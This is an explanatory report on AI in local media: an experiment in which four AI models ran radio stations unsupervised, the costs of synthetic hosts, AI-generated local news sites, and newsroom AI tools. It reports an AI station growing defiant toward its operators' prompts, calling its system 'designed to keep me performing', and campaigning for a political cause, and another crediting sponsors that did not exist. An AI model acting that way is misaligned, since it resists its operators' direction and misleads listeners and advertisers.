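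Google's Gemini ran a station called Backlink Broadcast. It began well, introducing "Here Comes the Sun" with the story of how George Harrison wrote it in Eric Clapton's garden while avoiding a meeting. After 96 hours, it was following descriptions of historical disasters with grimly apt pop songs. A passage about the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, led into Pitbull's "Timber". The model's written reasoning shows that it chose the song for the lyric "it's going down".

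On 17 December Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. The broadcasts filled with phrases such as "structural recalibration", and on 6 January the station began signing off with "Stay in the manifest". Eight days later it was using the phrase 229 times a day. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that the phrase occurred in 99% of the station's commentary for 84 days.

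Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, ran Grok and Roll Radio, and some of its working notes ended up in the broadcast. The station aired mathematical formatting code, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". Later, the station repeated the same weather report every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000 times. When Andon Labs switched it to Grok 4.3 in May, the speech sounded more natural, but only about 3% of the model's 5,404 messages contained any speech.

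This kind of repetition probably has a mechanical cause. An agent usually predicts its next words from text that includes its own earlier output. Once a phrase has appeared many times, the model becomes more likely to use it, and each new use raises that likelihood further. A human host who repeated herself this way would hear complaints from colleagues and listeners.

Political drift was most obvious on Thinking Frequencies, which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ran until April. After an immigration officer shot someone in Minneapolis, the station named the victim, condemned the White House and spent its remaining money on protest songs. Andon Labs thinks the choice of cause was probably arbitrary and that other news could have set off a similar campaign. The broadcasts later turned to unions and working conditions, including the station's own. In a long monologue on 4 March, the station described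 the system as "designed to keep me performing" and directed listeners to immigration justice organisations. Andon Labs sent automated messages of encouragement to keep the programme going, and the replies became more defiant. The station has been steadier since Andon Labs switched it to the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's GPT ran OpenAIR, which was the dullest station but the best from a licensee's point of view. Its introductions were slow and literary, and mentioned producers and release years. It referred to real political figures or institutions 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. Its vocabulary was also the most varied, with distinct words making up 35% of all the words it broadcast, though this percentage tends to fall as a text gets longer, which favors stations that say less.

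None of the stations came close to being a business. The only sponsorship deal any of the agents closed was with a start-up that paid $45 for a month of advertising on the Gemini station. Grok's station credited "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors" that did not exist. A local station that falsely named a real business as a sponsor could expect a complaint, even if an advertiser might laugh off the same mistake in an internet experiment. Andon Labs attributes the poor results partly to the basic software connecting the models to their tools, which it has since replaced.

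The experiment can't be used to rank the four companies' models. Each company had only one station, so chance events early on may have shaped everything that followed, and the model changes make it harder to identify causes. For example, the Gemini station's jargon could have come from the smaller model or from weeks of accumulated text. All four stations now use later models than the ones behind the most notorious broadcasts. Newer models have also come out since the results were published, including Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, according to News Radio 540's *Anthropic Lets Public Peek At Its Mythos Model* (2026).

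Better models may well avoid reading out the same forecast 40,000 times, but the risks of leaving a station unsupervised are likely to last longer. Andon Labs deliberately left the stations alone to see what would happen. An owner might do the same just to save money, and could take a long time to discover that her station was promoting a cause.

### What a synthetic host costs

The overnight host in the earlier example works 2,190 hours a year at $12 an hour. A synthetic host covering the same shift with four half-minute remarks an hour would make 8,760 remarks a year. Each remark would be about 75 words, or 450 characters, so the year's total would be 3.9 million characters. At $150 per million characters, a realistic price for a good cloned voice, the speech would cost about $590.

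For each remark, the language model might read 5,000 tokens of local information and write 1,000, most of them to work out what to say. That adds about $260 at typical prices for a capable commercial model, which are $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A ready-made product such as Futuri's would presumably cost more, because the vendor also charges for scanning sources and connecting the system to the playout software.

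The table compares this with a live host and with a voice-tracking host who records five hours of radio in one.

| Who presents the night shift | Paid hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Live host | 2,190 | $26,300 |
| Voice-tracking host | 438 | $5,300 |
| Synthetic host, nobody checks | 0 | $850 |
| Synthetic host, a person spends one minute on each script | 146 | $2,600 |
| Synthetic host, a person spends five minutes on each script | 730 | $9,600 |

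Voice-tracking had already removed four-fifths of the cost of a live host. Replacing the voice-tracking host with AI saves at most about another $4,450, and less if someone checks the AI's remarks. If checking takes more than about two and a half minutes per remark, the synthetic host costs more than the voice-tracked one. One minute is enough to spot a strange sentence, but not to call the council clerk to confirm a fact. A sensible compromise would be to check only the remarks that contain local facts, and not the song introductions.

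### What AI adds to voice-tracking

A Boise station was already passing off a San Diego host as local two decades before AI Ashley. When a station replaces a voice-tracked show with a synthetic one, its audience doesn't lose a local presenter, because the voice-tracked show didn't have one.

AI changes who chooses the words. A voice-tracking host who reads out a false story can say where she got it. With an unsupervised system, the nearest equivalent is a log of posts and prompts, which the station may not keep. AI can also respond to events that a recorded show would miss. Software can write and voice a storm warning in under a minute, while a host who recorded her evening show that morning can't mention a storm that arrives at six.

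The largest difference is how cheaply a company can add towns. A voice-tracking host has to record every local line herself, and she may want more money for each extra station. Once a company has cloned her voice, it can generate separate versions for fifty towns at the prices above. Barrett Media's column predicts that owners will do this. The fifty versions could serve those towns better than one generic show if each had accurate local information. But they would also need fifty times as much checking, and no single producer could know whether the information for every town was correct.

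iHeartMedia, the largest US radio company, has made the opposite bet. In November 2025 it adopted the slogan "Guaranteed Human" and promised listeners no AI-generated hosts and no songs by synthetic singers posing as people. The promise leaves room for AI behind the scenes. The News Radio 540 story about Claude Fable 5 comes from an iHeart station's website, and its metadata includes the keyword "ai-assisted". Nor does the promise require a host to be live or to live anywhere near the audience, so a show recorded in another state still qualifies. Because iHeart already voice-tracks so much of its schedule, it gives up only the last and smallest part of the saving.

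## How AI-written local news sites are made and paid for

A local news website is easier to fake than a radio station because it needs no licence or transmitter, and readers don't expect anyone to answer a phone. AI can provide a name that sounds local, a steady supply of articles and people who appear to have written them, but the operator still needs a source of income.

### Names, articles and invented reporters

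The name usually combines a town with a generic newspaper phrase, as in Good Day Fort Collins, Jackson Morning News or Daily Rio Rancho. An operator can also take over a name that residents already know. The Ashland Daily Tidings, in southern Oregon, began in 1876 and closed in 2023. Its website then reappeared with eight contributors, none of them a reporter working in the region, according to Van Wing's *Southern Oregon newspaper taken over by AI* (2024). InvestigateWest's *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism* reports that scammers had filled the site using AI and, in some cases, stolen identities. One byline was the name of a real journalist and author, who called the episode "quite terrifying". The old web address may have been as useful to the scammers as the name, because search engines rank a site partly by how many others link to it, and other sites had presumably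 been linking to the Tidings for years.

AI-written local news sites use software that searches for recent news about a place and has a language model rewrite what it finds. The software then adds a headline and a picture and publishes the page. A journalist at 404 Media tried this in 2024, spending $365.63 on a technology news site that ran by itself. On 17 June it published 53 articles, including a rewritten copy of a story the journalist had published that day. The method also works for audio. Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day* examined more than 100 of the network's episodes and found that they often repeated the facts, structure and even phrases of articles from local television stations and other outlets, in many cases minutes after the originals appeared.

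Prism News, an Israeli start-up, ran more than 200 such sites about American counties, hobbies and large employers. Its site for Grand Traverse County, in northern Michigan, published two to six local stories a day under nearly 40 bylines, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026). One story about a young chicken farmer summarised a report by UpNorthLive, a local outlet. Nobody from Prism had spoken to the farmer, and the AI-generated picture showed him on a farm that wasn't his. A picture with another story showed sheriff's deputies using a life raft to rescue people from a flood, but no such rescue had happened.

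None of the 40 reporters existed, including "Dr." Elena Rodriguez, whose byline appeared on coverage of a measles outbreak. A small "AI" mark beside each name on the site linked to an explanation, but Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* (2026) found no such notice on Prism's social media accounts, where many people would first see the stories. Before Prism, Hoodline, a local news company founded in 2014, gave its AI bylines realistic headshots and made-up biographies, according to Techdirt's *Yet Another Company Caught Using ‘AI’ To Quietly Create Fake Journalists*.

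### Who pays

| Source of income | Who pays | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Advertisers, through automated auctions | Many visitors |
| Selling links | Businesses that want to appear higher in search results | A site that search engines rank well |
| Reputation work | People or companies with embarrassing search results | Pages that rank above the embarrassing ones |
| Resale | Investors in domain names | A record of articles and search traffic |

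Most websites sell advertising space by auction. When a page loads, software sends a request to an exchange, where advertisers' programs bid for the space in a fraction of a second. Many advertisers specify the kind of person they want to reach and let the software choose the website, so a hotel chain can pay for space beside a copied story without anyone at the company knowing. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites and sells the results to advertisers, says ads for as many as 141 well-known brands appeared on AI-generated sites within two months.

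The largest reported earnings come from France. Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist who tracks AI-generated sites there, believes that at least two site owners have become millionaires, according to *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025). He said some operators hope to make thousands a day from advertising if their articles appear in Google Discover, a feed on Android phones and in Google's apps that suggests stories users haven't searched for.

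Those owners got rich on stories of national rather than local interest. The false stories Manach saw in Discover included claims that banknotes would disappear in France and that the government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine. Such stories can attract readers across the country, while a vote on a town's swimming pool interests a few thousand people at most. Operators who depend on advertising therefore have good reason to move away from local news, as the revived Tidings did with stories about fentanyl policy and Portland's burgers.

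Selling links requires far fewer readers. A business pays the operator to link to its website from what looks like a news article, hoping search engines will treat the link as a recommendation.

Drew Chapin, the man behind the South Florida Standard, does reputation work for a living. He advises people with damaging search results to publish enough other material to push the damaging pages down. WLRN reports that at least nine "reporters" on three of his sites had the same names as people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The motoring writer, for example, shared a name with someone convicted of selling Ferraris that did not exist. A search for such a name might then turn up the journalist first. The site's administrators called any resemblance coincidental, and Chapin wouldn't discuss clients. But at times in 2023, every reporter on the home page of his San Francisco Download had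 the name of someone convicted of fraud, including Chapin himself.

The administrators also said they planned to build up the South Florida Standard's standing with search engines, then sell the site to a domain investor. The buyer would get a web address with a history, much as the scammers in Ashland did.

### What each visitor would have to be worth

Chapin said his 17 sites produced more than 3,500 pages and drew more than 44,000 visitors in all, or about 13 visitors a page. He hasn't published his costs, apart from the $10 price of a domain name, but a range can be estimated from prices in other cases.

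| Costs counted | Total cost | Needed from each visitor to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 17 domain names at $10 | $170 | 0.4 cents |
| 17 sites at 404 Media's $365.63 | $6,216 | 14 cents |
| 3,500 pages at $10, the most that an article cost another AI news company, Nota | $35,000 | 80 cents |

Advertising rates for these sites aren't public, but if they earned $5 per thousand visitors, Chapin's sites would have made $220 in total, little more than enough to pay for the domain names. He judged the experiment a failure because search engines could distinguish his sites from real newspapers. Even so, one client paying a few thousand dollars to bury an old article would have brought in more than the advertising.

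The same assumption explains why operators keep publishing pages that hardly anyone reads. At the model prices used earlier for the synthetic radio host, turning a 3,000-token source article into a 1,000-token version costs about 2.4 cents, which five visitors would cover. An article that costs $10 would need 2,000 visitors. Tom Lappas, who publishes the Henrico Citizen in Virginia, told Poynter (2026) that a properly reported and checked article can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At $500, it would need 100,000 visitors, more people than live in most US counties. Real local papers avoid this problem only because they have subscribers and can charge local shops more for ads than automated auctions pay.

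A company that produces articles cheaply may still not earn enough to pay its staff. Prism had four employees and 200 sites. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, the sites would have had to earn an average of $2,000 a year each to cover that expense. At half a cent a visit, each site would have needed about 1,100 visits a day. One site covered Iron County, Michigan, which has fewer than 12,000 residents, so nearly one in ten would have had to visit every day.

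### Networks that promised to fill news deserts

Prism announced its launch in May 2026 as an answer to the loss of local newspapers. It planned to create hundreds of automated sites and sell advertising across all of them. It had venture capital but no reporters. Daniel Koren, a co-founder, told Spin Class that most of the sites had very little traffic and that many had virtually no readers because Google had not yet added them to its search index. By 17 August the sites were gone. Howard (2026), in *Prism News shuts down network*, found a notice in their place saying that Prism had completed its "initial experiment" and suspended all activity. The company gave no reason, but Howard had exposed its methods in July, and its money may also have run out. Three months, with many of the sites missing from Google's index, is too short a trial to show that the model can't make money, but the sites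 drew too few readers to suggest that it can.

Nota had a sounder business because its customers were newsrooms rather than readers. It sells them AI tools, and one deal, with the television company Nexstar, was worth $600,000. Its 11 county sites showed what the tools could do. Nota launched the sites in September 2025 with a press release about underserved communities. Two part-time editors eventually ran all 11, with a goal of 10 to 15 stories a day. Chief executive Josh Brandau said each story cost less than $10.

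That figure leaves little time for checking. One of the editors, Jorge Rodríguez, was paid $30 an hour by the end, so $10 bought 20 minutes of his work. Paying him to watch a recording of a three-hour council meeting would have cost $90. Rodríguez, who lives in Guatemala, searched for the name of the county he was covering, ran local outlets' articles through Nota's software and published the results under his own name. Dulce Ramos, who worked on the sites until December, did listen to meetings and use official websites, and she produced 10 to 15 stories a week.

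Poynter found more than 70 Nota stories that used the work of at least 53 journalists at 29 outlets without credit, and more than 30 copied images. One article copied from the Kansas City Star still said that "The Star" was not naming some students, though it mentioned the paper nowhere else. Some of the copied outlets belonged to companies that were paying for Nota's tools.

Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026) reports that its journalists contacted Nota on Friday 27 March about stories copied from the Henrico Citizen. Nota dismissed Rodríguez the following Monday, and all 11 sites were offline by Tuesday. Brandau blamed contractors for ignoring the company's editorial standards. Rodríguez apologised, but said that Nota had no written rules and had set a quota he could not meet with normal journalism. Ramos's output supports his claim about the quota.

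Good Daily lasted longer, perhaps because it copied less. Matthew Henderson ran it alone from New York, using AI to compile email newsletters for 355 towns and cities. *The nearly full list of Good Daily's AI-generated local newsletters* (Deck, 2025) includes 337 of them in 47 states. They all carried the same seven reader testimonials, according to KUNC's *Two Colorado cities are targets of AI-generated newsletters from NYC* (2025). The newsletters linked to the articles they listed, and Henderson argued that he was sending readers to human journalists. Limestone Post, a magazine in Bloomington, Indiana, objected that many people only skim the headlines, in which case Henderson gets advertising money without the outlets earning anything.

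In July 2025, Henderson sold Good Daily to 6AM City, a publisher of local newsletters, and became its vice president of engineering, according to eBiz Facts' *He Built 350+ AI Local Newsletters*. The price is not public. Caribbean Focus reports that the purchase took 6AM City from about 1.4 million subscribers to nearly 2 million. Good Daily therefore had close to 600,000, or about 1,700 per newsletter. It could reach them by email without waiting for a search engine to rank its pages.

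6AM City used to spend up to $250,000 on hiring staff to enter a new market. It now plans to start with an AI newsletter and involve more people once the market matures. That could bring paid writers to towns that would otherwise have none, but they may not cover public affairs, such as council discussions. 6AM City specialises in lifestyle and events, and it removed crime and politics from Good Daily's newsletters.

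### Dependence on Google

Unlike Prism and Chapin, National Today ranked high in Google's results. It filled one section of its website with AI-generated local news, and by early 2026 Google had indexed more than 850,000 pages from it. GSQi's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow* (2026), an analysis by a search consultant, reports that the pages appeared in Google News and in the Top Stories box above ordinary search results.

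Then the technology magazine Futurism published an investigation, and Google soon removed the whole section from its search results through a "manual action", a penalty that its staff impose after reviewing a site. Google cited "scaled content abuse", its term for mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings. National Today's other pages stayed in the results. ChatGPT also stopped citing most of the AI articles that GSQi tested, probably because it draws partly on Google's index when it searches the web.

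Google can therefore end such a business almost immediately, but it acted here only after a journalist drew attention to hundreds of thousands of pages. The company told Waugh that its systems keep the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. Manach says Discover can't cope with the French sites, and operators often move to new web addresses when someone exposes their sites.

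### How many sites there are

NewsGuard, which tracks what it calls AI content farms, had identified 3,006 of them in 16 languages by 17 March 2026, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues. A site qualifies only if AI produces a substantial part of its content, strong evidence shows that people don't properly check that content, an ordinary reader could assume that humans wrote it, and the site doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI. Detection software flags likely sites, and analysts review them to remove any flagged by mistake.

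This count covers more than synthetic local newspapers. Many of the sites have general names, such as Times Business News, and 358 belong to a pro-Russian influence operation with a political purpose. The criteria also exclude sites that disclose their methods, so the AI marks beside the bylines might have disqualified Prism's 200.

In April 2023, NewsGuard's analysts found 49 sites by searching for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. That method mainly catches careless operators, so some of the later growth may come from better detection. NewsGuard says the count more than doubled in the year to March 2026 and is rising by 300 to 500 sites a month. Going from 1,500 to 3,000 in a year takes only about 125 a month, so either the growth has sped up sharply or the new software is finding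 sites that analysts used to miss.

Manach's count for France alone is five times NewsGuard's total. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that he had found about 4,000 sites, mostly in French, by July 2025 and more than 15,000 a year later, and that fewer than 300 operators run most of them. He keeps the full list secret so that operators don't learn he is tracking them, which also prevents others from checking his count. But if he is even roughly right, NewsGuard's total is far too low as an estimate of all such sites.

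The advertising measurement company DoubleVerify also found that the number of low-quality AI sites rose more than fivefold between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, while traffic to them quadrupled, Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*. Average traffic per site therefore fell by about a fifth. The sites seem to be splitting an audience that is growing more slowly than their number.

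### Copies need originals

Almost all the articles on these sites began as someone else's work. Allan Leibowitz, who has run a website about electronic drums since 2010, found that Prism had published versions of eight of his ten most recent stories, including his own interviews and laboratory-style tests. He discovered this when Koren emailed him one of Prism's versions and suggested he share it with his readers. That article used figures from an out-of-date table and ranked the drums wrongly.

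Koren told Spin Class that Prism's software gathers facts from several independent sources and writes something entirely new, rather than copying articles. This distinction matters legally in the United States, where copyright protects wording and photographs but not facts. It matters less to Leibowitz, who was the only source for his own measurements. Similarly, if only one reporter attends a council meeting, her story has no other independent sources.

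The software copies existing material, so it works best in places that already have local news. Prism's network included Baltimore, Albuquerque, and Gallup, New Mexico. Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way* describes local news in Gallup as "thinning but not totally empty". Nota said it chose counties using Medill's data, but Axios found that several were not news deserts, and Johnson County, Kansas, already had its own outlets.

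In a real news desert, such as the five Illinois counties around Cairo, the same software would find mostly press releases and statewide stories. The result might resemble Nota's site for Weber County, Utah, which reported on 3 March 2026 that the state legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care. The legislature had passed the bill two years earlier, and the television report that Nota copied had no particular connection to Weber County.

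Ramos's method avoids this dependence because public records and recordings of meetings exist even in places without reporters. But the method takes hours of paid work, which Nota's $10 per story could not cover. A company that paid for that work would lose most of its cost advantage over a small newsroom.

### How much money the copies take

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Interlochen Public Radio that sites like Prism "siphon away ad dollars" from newsrooms. The documented amounts are mostly tiny. Nota carried no advertising, and Brandau said its copied stories got "maybe three, six, nine views" each, probably from his own engineers. Prism had hardly any readers. At the rate assumed above, real outlets would have gained a few hundred dollars in total if all 44,000 of Chapin's visitors had gone to them instead.

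The wider market for advertising on AI slop pages is larger but still small compared with publishers' other losses. DoubleVerify counted 834 million ad requests from these pages in September 2026, up from 184 million in January. At an assumed rate of $1 per thousand requests, that would be worth about $834,000 a month, shared among sites on every subject. Google sends publishers 4.6 billion fewer page views a month than at its peak during the Covid pandemic, according to FIPP, a trade association for publishers. Even if each ad request represented a page view taken from a real publisher, the total would equal only 18% of that loss. A page usually makes several requests, and at five per page the share falls below 4%. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of websites, but the gap would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal.

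Small publishers have lost the most from changes in search. FIPP reports that publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of their search traffic in two years. That group must include many local papers. USA Today Co., which owns many local papers, said that a drop in local content on Google Discover hurt its digital advertising revenue more in early 2026 than Google's AI-written answers did, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. Synthetic sites may have taken some of the places that local papers lost in search results and Discover, but nobody has shown how many.

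The averages could hide serious harm to particular outlets. While National Today's pages were in Top Stories, they took places that the original articles could not then fill, and no traffic figures for them are public. Good Daily had a real audience, and a bakery that buys space in a local newsletter may spend less on the local paper. A specialist such as Leibowitz can lose a good part of a small readership to a few copied articles.

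AI copying can burden the original publishers even if nobody reads the copies. Peter Schorsch, whose website Florida Politics was the source of much of the South Florida Standard's content, says that AI bots sometimes request so many pages at once that they overwhelm his site and shut out his readers. Journalists at Interlochen Public Radio, whose work Prism was rewriting, spent time finding errors in Prism's stories and sending in corrections, in effect editing for the company for free.

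## How established and civic newsrooms use AI for local coverage

AI could help local news most with public meetings. Many councils and school boards post recordings online that hardly anyone watches. Software that summarises these recordings works from a public record, so it doesn't depend on another outlet's reporting as Nota's copied articles did. It also doesn't replace anyone in a town where no reporter attends the council any more. Fast Company (2025) gives the usual example of a long school board meeting that would take a reporter several hours to cover. AI cuts this to minutes, which gives the reporter more time for stories that only a reporter can write.

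### From a recording to a newsletter

Tom Cochran and David Mortlock, two friends living on the coast of Maine, started Civic Sunlight in 2024 because they couldn't keep up with their town's government. Their software collects meeting transcripts from municipal websites and passes them through eight language models with different tasks. Subscribers get a free email, written entirely by the software, that divides the meeting into topics, with a short summary of each and a link to that moment in the video.

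Cochran told the Concord Monitor (2024), a New Hampshire newspaper, that adding a meeting costs about $25. At that rate, adding every meeting of a council that meets twice a month would cost about $600 a year. The $60,000 needed to employ one journalist in the eight-station example would pay for about 2,400 meeting summaries.

At first the founders gave each transcript only to ChatGPT, but its output contained so much invented material that they added the other models. Mistakes still got through. One newsletter amused its readers by misspelling Megunticook Lake. More seriously, the Concord newsletter reported in November 2024 that the city council had approved funding for a sports field and a library activity centre. The council had only discussed the field, and it had funded the activity centre years earlier. Catherine McLaughlin, the Monitor's city reporter, who had covered the meeting,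 said the software lacked the context to summarise those discussions and "just made something up".

*The Rise of AI Local News* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) gives Cochran's estimate that the summaries are typically 90% to 95% accurate, but he doesn't say what he is counting. If 95% of individual statements are right and errors are independent, a newsletter with 20 statements has a 36% chance of having no errors. At 90%, the chance is 12%. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but even a very good one can't infer from a transcript alone that a building opened last month.

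Residents and local journalists in Maine have been fairly welcoming. More than a thousand people signed up in the first ten months, about 50 for each of some twenty towns. The number of working journalists in Maine fell from 2,600 to a little over 700 in the 25 years to 2025, and the chairman of the Maine Trust for Local News, a network of local outlets, told CJR that the trust was exploring a partnership. The Concord Monitor was warier. Its parent company was considering using AI to keep track of meetings, but the Monitor's columnist wrote that the paper would never publish the output of software that made so much up.

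### Who checks the summaries

The Concord error was discovered because a reporter had been in the room. Cochran says that Belfast, Maine, had perhaps four reporters covering its council 25 years ago and now has none. A similar mistake there might never be corrected, although a suspicious resident could follow the link and watch the discussion.

The Midcoast Villager, a Maine weekly, avoids most of this risk by giving Civic Sunlight's summaries only to its reporters, who decide which meetings deserve a closer look. Alex Seitz-Wald, one of its editors, said the paper had never had enough staff to cover all those towns. If a summary is wrong, a reporter wastes an hour. A missed story is harder to notice, since a reporter is unlikely to check a meeting summarized as routine.

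At Inside Arlington, a Massachusetts project founded in 2023, one of the founders checked the AI summaries before publication, according to GBH News (2025), part of Boston's public broadcaster. South Shore News also promises human review. It uses AI to draft stories about meetings in 19 communities south of Boston, and its founder and editor, Justin Evans, sits on the selectboard (the elected executive) of one town in the area. An editor who holds local office has a conflict of interest, even if every summary is accurate. Evans does at least put his name on the site, disclose the use of AI and invite corrections.

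The website Citizen Portal shows what can happen when AI output is published without a careful check. On 29 December 2025 it posted *Media eligibility status* (2025), an item about Winter Harbor, Maine. The text was the AI's own note that a town meeting was worth covering, partly because of a "potentially consequential insurance denial discussion". The same day the site published *Audit of generated articles vs. transcript (categories)* (2025), in which the AI assessed its own drafts. It had marked the bidders' names and the repair estimates as "not specified" because the minutes didn't include them. That is better than inventing them, but a reporter would have called the town office to ask for them.

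### Patch's newsletters

Patch, a commercial network of local news sites, uses AI to compile newsletters rather than to cover meetings. A reader enters a zip code, and the software gathers links to local stories, events and posts from the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor. One subscriber is enough to start an edition. By March 2026, the newsletters covered 14,000 communities and had nearly a million subscribers, according to CJR's *Hyperlocal AI with a Million Subscribers* (2026). That is an average of about 70 subscribers per community. Patch had dropped an earlier version with human curators because it was too expensive.

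Most of these places have no Patch reporter. Mike Carraggi, a product manager at Patch, told GBH News that in such communities "we're a platform now", not a publisher. Patch relies on the websites it links to for fact-checking, but this doesn't help when the software picks the wrong website. Warren St. John, the chief executive, said readers complain several times a week about receiving news from the wrong Springfield. An edition for Frederick, Maryland, contained nothing from the city's newspaper, which publishes six days a week.

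St. John said Patch tries to keep niche or divisive topics, such as local politics, out of the newsletters. A subscriber would probably hear about a Greek food festival but not a vote on the swimming pool. The newsletters seem to do other publishers little harm, since Patch sends readers to their sites and only two outlets have opted out. But they are a weak substitute for a paper that covered the council. Patch is also developing a tool to summarise town meetings for its own journalists.

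### Cleveland's AI rewrite desk

At the Cleveland Plain Dealer, software drafts articles from facts that people gather. The newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, according to Oremus and Nover's *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026). In January 2026 the paper's editor, Chris Quinn, hired an "AI rewrite specialist". Reporters send the specialist their notes and quotations, and he prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT to produce a draft, checks it, and returns it to the reporter for a final review. The AI's most common errors are in quotations, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, said in February that no such errors had been published.

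Atassi also said that reporters were producing as many stories as before and had gained a day a week for reporting. This is hard to reconcile with what Oremus and Nover found in three suburban counties, where the paper expects reporters to file four stories a day, or 20 a week. Dulce Ramos, who listened to meetings for Nota's sites, managed 10 to 15 a week. Some of the Cleveland stories are rewritten press releases, but a reporter with two hours per story can't attend many council meetings.

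The paper's tools have led to some original reporting. Software that scans transcripts of school board meetings alerted Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, to overcrowding at a high school. She reported the story, and then a longer one about how rapid growth was straining a small farming community. This is good evidence that AI can find leads, though it concerns the scanning tool and not the rewrite desk.

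Several current and former journalists object to the changes. One told Oremus and Nover that AI stories are published with minimal safeguards, which Quinn denies. Another worried that young reporters would lose valuable training, and a third said a performance review had faulted them for using AI too little. *AI Didn't Write This*, from a veteran journalist's newsletter, Convulsions, complains that AI has "robbed reporters of at least half the job". Writing a story also helps reporters find gaps in their reporting. A reporter writing that the council postponed its decision on the pool may realise that she never asked until when, but a language model can produce a smooth paragraph that leaves out the date.

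AI-drafted articles carry a note disclosing this, but the byline mentions the AI desk only if the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release. Quinn compares AI to Microsoft Excel, which nobody discloses using. Poynter reports that the paper has since published AI-generated videos without disclosure, including one with animated avatars of Quinn and a colleague. Quinn defended the videos by saying the paper lacked the resources to make them any other way.

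### Press releases in the Boston suburbs

USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, is the largest newspaper publisher in the United States. In 2025 its papers around Boston began using a tool called Espresso to draft articles from community announcements. The articles carried the byline of Beth McDermott, who the company confirmed to GBH News was a real person. A note below each article states that journalists took part in every step, from gathering the information to publication. Burt Herman, who co-founded the media nonprofit Hacks/Hackers, objected that readers couldn't tell how much of a story was McDermott's own reporting.

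An announcement gives only the sender's side. In August 2025 the company's Burlington Free Press, in Vermont, had two Espresso stories on its front page. One was seven paragraphs long, and its only quotation came from a museum's press release, according to the blog post *Back to the N.Y.S.V.E.C.U* (2025). Notices about museum exhibitions do little to replace the reporting that the suburbs have lost, although they are harmless and small papers printed press releases long before AI. The Local News Initiative's *Haunted By Ghost Papers* (2024) describes how the company had already closed or gutted many of its Massachusetts weeklies. In Melrose, the web address of a paper that had operated for 119 years now leads to a generic regional page, CommonWealth Beacon reports.

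During contract negotiations, the company's staff also criticized its plan to hire for AI jobs in sports, partly because readers had mocked its AI-written match reports in 2023. At McClatchy, another newspaper chain, a negotiator assured the Sacramento Bee's union that the company's AI tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) covers the dispute as an example of machines making errors.

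### How much newspaper text AI writes

Unlike most newsrooms, these have talked about their use of AI. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) tested 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, the AI detector they used, labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, 9.1% in all.

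False positives can explain few of the roughly 17,000 articles, out of 186,507, that Pangram flagged for AI use. Pangram's maker reports an error rate of 0.001% on human-written news, and an independent test found 0.08%. When Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 187 of the 186,507 articles. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but in a sample of 1,000 articles, a rival detector's labels matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels and 78% of its "AI" labels.

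AI text appeared in 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones, though circulation figures were available for only about half of all the papers. A minority of heavy users raised the average for the smaller papers, half of which had AI text in less than 3% of their articles. Use also varied by owner. Advance, which owns the Plain Dealer, used AI in 81% of its weather stories, and Boone Newsmedia used it across many subjects. AI text appeared in 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish.

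Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, to check whether they disclosed any use of AI. Only seven did, and 186 of the newspapers had no public AI policy.

A detector identifies AI wording, which is poor evidence of who gathered the facts. An article that ChatGPT wrote from a reporter's notes on a council meeting may get the same label as one that a site copied from a rival. Among flagged articles with a quotation of more than 50 words, 76% contained at least one such quotation that appeared to be in a person's own words, so many of these stories probably rest on real sources.

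In a manual review of 200 articles, 41% of those labelled AI-generated contained at least one false or invented claim, compared with 5% of those labelled human-written. Most of the quotations in a Suncoast News story about a Board of Commissioners meeting did not match the transcript. The Plain Dealer says it catches this kind of error. AI may not have caused the whole difference in accuracy, since papers that publish unchecked AI drafts may be careless in other ways.

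Later research has not produced a comparable national figure. The Maryland team added articles up to June 2026 and rescored the older ones with a newer version of Pangram, but the announcement, in AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026), gives no new overall share. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) summarises a separate study of more than 40,000 news articles, which used several detectors and also found that local and college outlets were adopting AI fastest. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) that in November 2026 Pangram labelled 188 of 1,000 recent US news articles as AI. They collected those articles to compare detectors, so the result does not show that the share has doubled since 2025.

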